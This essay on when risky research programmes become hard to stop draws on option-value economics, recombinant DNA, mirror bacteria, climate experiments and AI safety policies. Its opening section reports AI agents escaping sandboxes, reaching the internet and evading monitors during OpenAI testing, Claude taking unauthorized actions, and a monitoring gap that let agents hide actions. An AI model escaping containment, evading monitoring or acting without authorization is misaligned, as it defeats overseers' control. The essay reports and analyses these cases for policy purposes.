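*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. Anthropic's decision to pause some AI training that month was more of a reversal. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it kept to its safety measures.

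OpenAI used its September pause to test its own defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws it had not known about. It fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and restarted training. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route they could exploit with effort.

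The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October, three weeks after restarting training, that it had restarted with internet access barred. On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

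The September pause did fairly well on Andow's test, because a warning led to a halt, then an investigation, then repairs. But OpenAI, which wanted to resume training, also decided when it was safe to do so. McKinnon's proposal would give that decision to someone else. An 11-day halt is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI could stop for a year if it found a problem it couldn't fix.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights before it began pretraining, the first stage of training. Delaying a training run is easier than interrupting one, since nobody has yet spent money on the run. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number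 of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a greater sacrifice. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the company moved something, because its stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The commentary also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

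The delay was short given how fast the work was moving. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at that speed would have brought the same progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed. Only the pretraining of one model was late, so progress did not stop entirely.

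Rivals limit how much longer such a pause could last. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week pause uses up nearly half its lead. Anthropic's policy lets it stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead, so a pause could end because a competitor has caught up, with the safety problem still unsolved. McKinnon describes the same coordination effect among countries.

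Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland, who wants an immediate pause, disagrees about feasibility. He thinks a pause would show China that the United States was serious, and he would use it to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan addresses the coordination effect directly, but it depends on an agreement that no government has yet made.

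If AI training stopped, existing models would keep working, so there would be no termination shock of the kind associated with stopping stratospheric aerosol injection. A comparable danger would arise if people stopped maintaining safety tools while the models stayed in use. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system that is safe only because researchers keep updating its monitor. Cancelling the monitoring research could then be more dangerous than never having started it.

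### Research agendas that lock in

A field can become attached to ideas as well as to financial interests and infrastructure such as data centres. McKinnon cites some evidence of this in geoengineering, where the way researchers framed their assessments seems to have narrowed the options they considered.

Some people in AI safety suspect that their field has already locked in some research directions. One suggested example is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act on the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own situation. Many early AI safety researchers were interested in it and in related ideas, such as the view that every possible mathematical structure exists. It is easy to imagine these ideas remaining in a few obscure papers while the first researchers trained their successors to work on something else.

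But being able to imagine a different history doesn't show that it was likely. The ideas may have spread because they answered real questions, as petrol cars may have won because they were better. Stronger evidence would come from researchers who started elsewhere and never met the first group. If they kept arriving at the same questions, the agenda would look less like an accident.

People have also predicted lock-ins that did not happen. One worry was that researchers would keep writing reward functions by hand because their textbooks and software made that easiest, even if it was less safe than learning rewards from people's judgements. Developers later used learned rewards widely in chat models. Such habits can be inconvenient to break without being permanent. Companies will break them when the alternative gives them a better product, but they have less reason to when it is only safer.

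The danger for a funder is that few researchers will be left who disagree with the programme it supports. If one approach to interpretability receives nearly all the grants for ten years, its specialists will review the next round of proposals, and they will tend to judge other approaches by its standards. If the funder then stopped the grants, few people in the field would be trained to do anything else.

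### Signs that stopping is becoming costly

The clearest sign that a programme has become hard to stop is that salaries and budgets depend on it continuing. The number of staff matters less than whether they could do something else. Anthropic could move researchers from capabilities to safety during its delay, so the work could slow down without those people losing their jobs. A team whose skills, equipment and visas are all tied to one project has much more reason to defend it. A reviewer can ask how many people would have to leave if the funding ended this year, and whether anyone has set aside money to close the project.

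Another sign is that rivals have begun to cite the programme as a reason for their own. Stopping the original then no longer removes its effect, because the rival programmes already have staff and budgets. A reviewer can find evidence of this in competitors' funding requests, ministers' speeches and companies' explanations for their release dates. The sign is ambiguous, since a rival that had already decided to go ahead may be using the programme as an excuse.

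The alternatives to a programme may also be losing money and people. Suppose a funder gives half of its budget to one method and half to three others. If the first method's share reaches 90 percent five years later, the funder can still redirect the grants in a single meeting. But if the last group that knew how to use one of the other methods has broken up, restoring that method could take as long as training new doctoral students. Keeping a small group going costs money every year, but is often cheaper than rebuilding it.

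Promises of results are the easiest sign to check because people usually write them down. Anthropic's stock-market filing warned investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company then raised $81 billion from investors who expect it to grow. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay, so the delay evidently did not put investors off, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Investors might react differently to a two-year delay. Promises to a regulator can also make research harder to stop, for example if a government bases a safety rule on a monitoring method that researchers have promised but not finished.

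None of these signs proves that a programme should stop, because good programmes also acquire staff, imitators and promises. A vaccine programme would be hard to close partly because it saves lives. Reviewers may be able to tell the cases apart using McKinnon's definition. At each renewal, they can ask the applicants what losses stopping today would cause, and whether they would start the programme now if it did not already exist. If they would not, and avoiding those losses is their main reason to continue, waiting another year will probably make the programme harder to stop.

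## Weighing what is learned against what is committed

A research programme that is becoming hard to stop may still be worth funding if its findings could prevent a much larger mistake. Economists usually weigh the value of learning against the loss of options with a model from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. A planner decides how much of a natural area to develop now, then decides later how much of the rest to develop. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development would earn today but won't learn how valuable the untouched land will be until after the first decision and before the second.

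Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note that a planner who works only with averages and ignores information still to come always understates the case for preservation. Such a planner will develop too readily, even if they don't mind risk, because the advantage of waiting comes from being able to change the plan.

An island government, for example, could release a foreign beetle that eats a damaging weed. Releasing it now would save $10 million of crops this season. After that, the beetle is equally likely to keep to the weed, which would be worth another $30 million, or to turn to the crops, which would cost $40 million. Nobody could recapture the beetles. Scientists could instead study the beetle in a sealed greenhouse and find out which it would do, but the island would lose this season's $10 million.

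| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 | 5 |
| Never release | | 0 |
| Wait without studying | The better of 0 and ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 | 0 |
| Study, then decide | ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 | 15 |

If the government only compares releasing the beetle now with never releasing it, it will go ahead for an expected gain of $5 million. Studying the beetle first is worth three times as much, because the government can drop the plan if the results are bad.

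### Two option values

Two different numbers describe the advantage of waiting, and people often confuse them. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference. Quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before an irreversible choice, assumes that the planner waits. It compares learning in the meantime with learning nothing:

quasi-option value = 15 − 0 = 15

The other number comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment. It compares the best choice for someone who can wait and learn with the best choice for someone who must act now or never:

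Dixit-Pindyck option value = max(5, 15) − max(5, 0) = 10

Which of the two numbers to use depends on whether the government could release now. Suppose the greenhouse study costs $12 million. If the law forbids a release this year, the study is worth buying, since it provides $15 million of value. If the government is free to release now, studying first leaves $3 million, less than the $5 million from an immediate release. In that case, the government should pay at most $10 million for the chance to wait and learn, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value.

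Traeger also shows that quasi-option value alone isn't enough to decide whether to wait. The planner has to add the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without learning anything first. In the beetle example this is zero, because releasing late without new information loses $5 million on average. It is positive in one of Traeger's own examples, where a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chance, so doing it now is worth 1 on average. If a delay shrinks all later values by a tenth, the simple option value is 0.9 and the quasi-option value is 0.45. Their sum, 1.35, is more than the value of acting now, so the planner should wait, even though the quasi-option value alone is well below 1. If a delay shrinks later values by 40 percent, the sum is only 0.9 and the planner should act at once.

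Published figures can mislead because sources use the same name for different quantities. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice. For the beetle that gives 10, which Traeger would call the Dixit-Pindyck value. The guide also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's benefits as if it were a separate good, like clean water. A planner can get the right answer by comparing the totals in the table, without calculating either option value.

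Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes another use of the idea, as a tax on committing early. Under an ordinary calculation, the government should release the beetle immediately if doing so earns more than $5 million this season, enough to cover the average later loss. If it could study the beetle first, it should release it now only if that earns more than $20 million. A $15 million tax on early release would lead a government that left the study out of its calculation to the right decision. The tax equals the quasi-option value in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, but the two can differ when the planner chooses how much to develop.

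### When the study brings on the release

In the 1974 models, information arrives as time passes and influences the later decision only through what it reveals. Research on a real technology can influence the decision in other ways. Beetles may escape from the greenhouse, as AI agents escaped from their sandboxes. A developer may release something that is still too dangerous because of a partly reassuring result. The breeders may also have hired staff and promised farmers a product before they get the bad news.

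Let *s* be the probability that the study leads to a release whatever it finds. A release that ignores the findings is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 40, or −5. The study is then worth

15(1 − *s*) − 5*s* = 15 − 20*s*

Studying the beetle first is better than releasing it now if *s* is below 50 percent, and better than leaving it alone if *s* is below 75 percent. On these numbers, the government could accept even a badly run laboratory.

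Suppose the beetle might attack a staple crop across the whole region, so that the bad outcome costs $400 million instead of $40 million. A release made regardless of the findings is then worth −$185 million, and the study is worth 15 − 200*s* million dollars.

| Chance that the study forces a release | Value if the bad outcome costs $40 million | Value if it costs $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
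| 5 percent | 14 | 5 |
| 7.5 percent | 13.5 | 0 |
| 20 percent | 11 | −25 |
| 50 percent | 5 | −85 |

The limit for beating inaction falls from 75 percent to 7.5 percent, even though the study is the same and is still worth $15 million with a sound laboratory. So the case for research depends on *s* and the size of the worst outcome, as well as on how much the researchers might learn.

The study has to be worth more than leaving the beetle alone, since no sensible government would release it now. Comparing the study with an immediate release is therefore misleading here. An immediate release is worth −$175 million, so the study is better unless *s* exceeds 95 percent, and an applicant could truthfully say that studying the beetle is far safer than releasing it.

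If *p* is the probability that the beetle is safe, *G* the later gain and *L* the later loss, the study beats inaction as long as

*s* < *pG* / ((1 − *p*)*L*)

A forced release does harm only if the beetle is dangerous, because the government would have released a safe one anyway. The chance that people go ahead after bad news is therefore what matters, and it is also central to Andow's version of the slippery-slope worry. Fisher and Hanemann say more generally that information has no economic value to a policymaker who is no longer free to act on it.

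The study could also be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, whether the beetle is safe or dangerous. With a possible loss of $400 million, following its advice is worth 15 × 0.95 − 200 × 0.05, or $4.25 million, instead of $15 million. The limit on *s* drops from 7.5 percent to about 2.2 percent. If the study is right less than 93 percent of the time, the government should leave the beetle alone even after a favourable result. A safety test accurate enough for a modest risk may therefore be useless for a very large one.

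### What only action can teach

Researchers can't learn everything about how a beetle behaves among wild plants by studying it in a greenhouse. When some information comes only from carrying out part of the action, the advice to wait changes. In 1984, Miller and Lad and, separately, Freeman showed that if a planner can learn only by developing land, it is best to develop at least a little of it now. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything, in which case the planner should develop either the whole area or the smallest piece possible.

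Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, make the more realistic assumption that developing more land makes learning more likely, just as a company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is oil. They set the chance of learning in time at *q* + *λd*, where *q* is the chance of learning just by waiting, *d* is the share of the land developed now and *λ* measures how much development raises the chance of learning. The testing value is what this extra source of information adds to the best plan that relies on waiting alone.

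To apply this to the beetle, imagine an archipelago whose islands are too far apart for beetles to cross. The government can release them on a share *d* of the islands. Those islands earn an average of 5 per unit. The rest are worth 15 per unit if the answer arrives in time and nothing otherwise, so the whole plan is worth

5*d* + 15(1 − *d*)(*q* + *λd*)

With the loss back at $40 million and *λ* at 0.5, the best plans are:

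| Chance of learning by waiting | Best plan without testing | Best plan with testing | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Release everywhere (5.0) | Release on 63 percent of islands (6.0) | 1.0 |
| 30 percent | Release everywhere (5.0) | Release on 53 percent (6.6) | 1.6 |
| 40 percent | Release nowhere yet (6.0) | Release on 43 percent (7.4) | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | Release nowhere yet (7.5) | Release on 33 percent (8.3) | 0.8 |

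The table illustrates Attanasi and Montesano's main result. When planners can learn only by waiting, the best choice is nearly always full development or none, but when they can learn by testing, partial development is often best. In the first two rows, testing also protects islands that the government would otherwise have exposed. People who oppose every pilot may therefore get more of what they fear if the alternative is a full release.

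In the table, the testing value rises at first with the chance of learning by waiting, then falls once waiting has become attractive in its own right. The paper also claims that the testing value always rises with that chance, but its own formulas don't support this.

Releasing beetles on a third of the islands is a large experiment. The shares are this large because of the model's assumption that the chance of learning grows in proportion to the release. Small experiments are best justified when they yield far more information than their size would suggest. For example, if a release on 1 percent of the islands were certain to settle the matter, it would be worth $14.9 million, almost as much as a perfect greenhouse study.

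They need to be even more informative when the worst outcome is severe. If the possible loss is $400 million and there is no other way to learn, a trial on 1 percent of the islands is worthwhile only if it has at least a 12 percent chance of settling the question. A trial on 5 percent needs at least a 61 percent chance, and a trial on more than 7.9 percent is not worthwhile even if it is certain to settle the question.

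All of this depends on the beetles being unable to fly between the islands. If they can, a release on one island is a release on all of them, and the share *d* is meaningless. A hosted model offered to 1 percent of customers is contained because the company can still switch the service off. Downloadable weights are not contained, and a sandboxed test is small only as long as nothing escapes the sandbox.

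The forest model is a poor guide to small experiments in two other ways. It assumes that results on a small plot show what would happen on a large one, but some effects appear only at full scale, as McKinnon objects about outdoor tests of solar geoengineering. It also assumes the planner remains free to leave the rest of the forest alone. If a successful trial persuades farmers, officials and investors so firmly that they won't accept a bad result from the next one, the trial has raised *s*.

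A reviewer can start by asking whether the applicants could learn the same thing without intervening at all. Much interpretability research on a private model needs no deployment, so the applicants don't have to justify one by what it would teach them. To justify a trial with real customers, they should be able to say what it would reveal that a closed test could not.

### When learning favours a bigger commitment

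In economics, the "irreversibility effect" is the rule that a planner who expects to learn more should start with the more flexible choice. The rule is reliable for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release beetles on a single island, but less so when the planner chooses an amount and the benefits aren't proportional to it.

Larry Epstein gave the best-known counterexamples in 1980. In one, a firm has to buy its machinery now but can hire workers later, after it learns the price of its product. Expecting to learn the price can make it worth buying more machinery, because the firm can hire more people if the price is high. Whether it does depends on how easily workers can replace machines and on how output grows with the size of the firm. A firm that expects to learn may therefore be right to make a larger irreversible investment than one that doesn't.

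Later economists proposed other conditions for the rule. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont looked at the shape of the benefits, while Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich looked at the planner's attitude to risk. Readers could easily conclude that the irreversibility effect rarely holds.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the effect can hold without these conditions, although the conditions do guarantee it. When they slightly altered Freixas and Laffont's numerical counterexample, the effect returned even though the condition still failed. They also define flexibility differently, by how close the first choice is to the one that leaves the most freedom later, and conclude that the effect still holds in Epstein's example of the firm. They accept two exceptions but consider them special cases that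 are probably unimportant in practice.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as flexible. A large factory is hard to undo, but it also lets a firm do things later that it couldn't do with a small one. Similarly, a safety institute that hires fifty researchers before it knows which methods work commits itself to paying their salaries, but without the researchers it might be unable to use what it learns.

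### When waiting also forecloses something

So far, leaving the beetle alone has kept every option open, but doing nothing often closes some off. Fisher and Hanemann study a government deciding whether to control pollution in a lake, where doing nothing may be the irreversible mistake. Cleaning the water may not bring back the trout once another species has taken their place. They call a period "critical" if a government that fails to act during it could never expect to gain by acting later, whatever it learned. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting at once. If the pollution does lasting damage only after a delay, so that the government still has time to act, the prospect of learning could favour either acting now or waiting.

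Under their definition, a decision is irreversible if people would never want to reverse it, even if they physically could. A town might be able to turn a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but if this would never be worth the cost, the decision to permit the mill is irreversible in practice.

In the beetle example, a delay may eliminate the gain from releasing the beetles later. If there is a 50 percent chance that the weed will spread beyond the beetles' control during the study, the study is worth $7.5 million instead of $15 million, which is still better than releasing now. If the chance is above two-thirds, the government should release the beetles without studying them, provided that the worst loss is only $40 million.

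Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that emitting greenhouse gases and spending money to cut emissions are both hard to reverse. The gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that replaces its coal plants can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a government that can make one costly cut in emissions at a time of its choosing. When the future amount of pollution is only slightly uncertain, either reason can outweigh the other. When it is uncertain enough, the government should cut emissions immediately.

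This is because damage in their model rises faster than pollution does. If damage is the square of the amount of pollution, a certain 10 units does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of 5 or 15 does 125 on average. More uncertainty therefore raises the expected damage but not the cost of the cut. Pindyck had found the opposite for uncertainty about how much society would mind the damage, where more uncertainty meant the government should wait longer. So not knowing enough yet can be a reason either to wait or to act sooner, depending on what is unknown. Saphores and Carr call their model too simple to capture global warming, partly because it leaves out technological change.

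An applicant who proposes years of study should therefore say what will become impossible in the meantime. Waiting may rule out nothing if nobody is close to using the technology being studied. But if a safety rule has to be in place before an industry grows powerful enough to block it, losing the chance to adopt the rule could matter more than everything the study might find.

### Rivals who don't wait

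The planner in the 1974 models owns the whole forest. Suppose instead that a neighbouring island is considering releasing the same beetle, and that its beetles could cross the strait. If the neighbour has a probability *r* of releasing them before the study ends, the study is worth 15 − 20*r* with the smaller loss, the same formula as for a forced release. If *r* is above 50 percent, the government does better to release the beetles itself and at least save this season's crops.

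The larger loss reverses this advice. If the neighbour has a 50 percent chance of going ahead, studying is the best choice at −$85 million, compared with −$92.5 million for doing nothing and −$175 million for releasing now. Releasing now becomes the best choice only if the neighbour is more than 95 percent likely to go ahead. So "they will do it anyway" is a weak argument for taking a step whose harm everyone would share, unless moving first would stop the rival or make the result safer.

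A reckless rival can strengthen the case for research. Suppose that without any study there is a 10 percent chance that someone will release the beetle in ignorance. With the larger loss, doing nothing is then worth −$18.5 million instead of zero. The study is better than doing nothing as long as the total chance of a forced release is below 16.75 percent, up from 7.5 percent. This supports Parson's objection to holding back geoengineering research. But that total includes the risk from any rivals who start their own programmes because of the study, so the applicants must count the danger they add as well as the danger that already exists.

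Rivals can also provide information. In earlier work on two competing planners, Attanasi and Montesano found that even a planner who preserves everything can benefit from testing, which makes sense if one planner can learn from the other's experiment. This gives each island a reason to let the other go first, but waiting is a good strategy only if the effects of the first island's mistake stay on that island.

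### Probabilities nobody can estimate

The beetle example gives probabilities that a reviewer would seldom have. The OECD guide says we have very little idea how likely the different outcomes of global warming are. It adds that waiting can still help if we learn something about the probabilities, but not if our ignorance can't be reduced.

Estimates of these option values differ widely. The guide describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for deciding now rather than a year later was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. That survey is weak evidence because it had 158 respondents and asked about hypothetical payments. It is hard to infer much from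 either result about a technology that nobody has used.

A reviewer can still work out how small *s* would have to be. The table gives the highest chance of a forced release at which a perfectly accurate study is still better than leaving the beetle alone, assuming nobody else would release it.

| Chance that the beetle is safe | Worst loss $40 million | Worst loss $400 million | Worst loss $4 billion |
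|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.83 percent | 0.083 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 7.5 percent | 0.75 percent |
| 90 percent | No limit | 67.5 percent | 6.75 percent |

In some cells of the table, a rough guess is enough. If the limit is 75 percent, almost every laboratory is run well enough for the study to go ahead. If the limit is 0.083 percent, nobody could know that a programme is below it. An applicant could also tilt the result by claiming a higher chance of safety, since raising it from 50 to 90 percent makes the limit nine times as high, and that chance is often what the research is supposed to discover.

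If the worst outcome has no upper bound, the limit falls to zero and the formula rules out research that carries any risk. But a disaster that the research might have prevented could be just as bad, in which case the same reasoning rules out doing nothing. A reviewer who finds an unlimited loss on one side of the calculation should look for one on the other side before drawing any conclusion.

A reviewer can't get a precise value for *s* from past programmes either. Being 95 percent confident that it is below 7.5 percent would take clean records from about 39 comparable programmes, more than any field discussed so far can provide. The reviewer has to judge *s* from the programme itself, by finding out who could refuse to go ahead after a bad result and what they would lose by refusing.

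## Classifying a proposal and setting its stopping points

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the risks. They were most worried about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. Nobody could enforce the request, but biologists seem to have followed it. Since then, biologists, climate scientists and AI companies have written rules about which work may go ahead and which must wait, and these rules differ a good deal in who can stop the work.

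### Recombinant DNA

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the experiments could resume. They graded experiments by how dangerous the new organism might be and matched each grade with precautions, without trying to separate research from application. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

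The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, a sealed suite built for the most dangerous germs. Host bacteria ranged from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a crippled strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in further tests. Stronger protection of one kind could make up for weaker protection of the other. A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA could use a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain, or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. The NIH banned some experiments outright, including any deliberate release of the new organisms into the environment.

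The NIH could withhold grants, so its rules bound the people it funded, while companies followed them voluntarily. Local governments could also step in. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the higher-risk experiments for several months. A panel of residents studied the question, and in early 1977 the city let the work go ahead with extra conditions.

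The NIH changed its rules as evidence came in. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice in a high-containment laboratory, and found the DNA far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. It also softened the ban on releases, and in 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge blocked the test the next year because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. A company sprayed a strawberry plot with such bacteria in 1987.

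Biologists had stopped, learned something relevant and then continued, which is how a stopping point is meant to work. But the news was good and the researchers wanted looser rules, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have accepted tighter ones as readily if the mice had fallen ill. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the grades covered accidents but not deliberate misuse of the methods.

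### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned against making one in the journal *Science*. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

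The 2024 group put the stopping point before mirror bacteria exist, recommending that funders refuse to support any attempt to create them unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. The group did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The Asilomar participants had relied on containment for most experiments, but the 2024 group doubted that containment would be enough, because a single escape could be impossible to reverse and somebody could deliberately remove any weakness that designers had built into the bacteria.

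Biologists have since disagreed about how early to stop work that could lead to mirror life. A UNESCO bioethics committee called in 2025 for a worldwide moratorium on creating it. Some researchers would stop earlier, before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also provide one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Stopping before that point could prevent the development of some useful medicines, while stopping later means relying on every laboratory to halt when few steps remain.

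Funders and universities can refuse to support the work, but no treaty deals specifically with mirror bacteria. Restraint is still easy because few jobs and no products depend on making these bacteria. That would change if a drug industry grew up around mirror ribosomes before anyone agreed on where to stop.

### Outdoor climate experiments

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set more exact limits for its climate-cooling programme. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, an outdoor experiment must be limited in size and release nothing toxic, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The team must also consult local people and commission an independent environmental and legal assessment. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

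An independent committee then examines the plan. It can recommend refusal and criticise the outcome in public, but ARIA's chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament, makes the decision. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes the committee's letter with the chief executive's reply and explains any disagreement between them.

One project that has been through this process aims to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto the surface to freeze. The Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on 9 December 2025, subject to conditions. Nine days later Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, agreed to fund tests in the Canadian Arctic from January to the summer of 2026. Thickened ice lasts longer than a day, so the project presumably qualified as fully reversible because the ice melts.

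Gur's letter, ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), shows how much the wording of a stopping point matters. He required the team to tell the two nearby communities, before starting, how they could withdraw consent and how the team would handle dissent. This gives residents a way to object but leaves the team to work out what counts as withdrawal. Gur also ordered an independent check of compliance with the law and Indigenous rights. If the plans failed that check, ARIA's own staff were to review the experiments, which is weaker than requiring the team to stop them.

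Other tests would start later. SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments* describes a project that would send two or three ships to spray seawater towards clouds over areas of up to 10 km by 10 km. OKdiario's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that outdoor seawater spraying would not begin before 2028.

ARIA has rules covering each experiment, but its *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling after the experiments end, or who would control it. In two studies that ARIA funded, politics and strategic competition tended to drive negotiations over climate cooling, and scientific experts were often overlooked.

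### If-then commitments

AI companies mostly classify models by capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", which require delaying development or deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. He calls capability X a tripwire. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if it could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

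The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It would also have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

No one can test this tripwire directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that answers them badly is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model can. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards come into force before a model reaches the tripwire. Suppose the danger begins at 80 points on some test and a model can gain up to 15 points between one test and the next. A developer that waits for a score of 80 might see 79 and then 94, so it should act at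 65.

Many companies have adopted some version of the idea. In May 2024, sixteen agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one by 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating requires safeguards before deployment, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

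Practice has changed since Karnofsky wrote. Under the rules he described, OpenAI would stop developing a model that still rated as critical after counting its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level before its release, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. The release need not have broken the older rule, which also counted safeguards. But under both the older and newer rules, OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so how firm a tripwire is depends on that judgement.

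Karnofsky also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks regulation will have to replace those promises. OpenAI now says it wants regulation too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained which of its practices correspond to Californian and European law and noted that others go further. A company can usually drop these additional practices without breaking any law.

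### Safety cases before training

Under an if-then commitment, work continues until a test gives cause for concern. With a safety case, the developer must first argue that going ahead is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

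The proposal is unusually clear about who can stop a run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

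Three vetoes are much more likely to stop an unsafe run if the reviewers who hold them judge independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of blocking an unsafe run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). If they all rely on the same evidence and feel the same pressure to proceed, it could be as low as 40 percent. The dissenting report should improve the evidence, but it wouldn't remove the shared pressure, because all three reviewers would still work for the company that wants the model.

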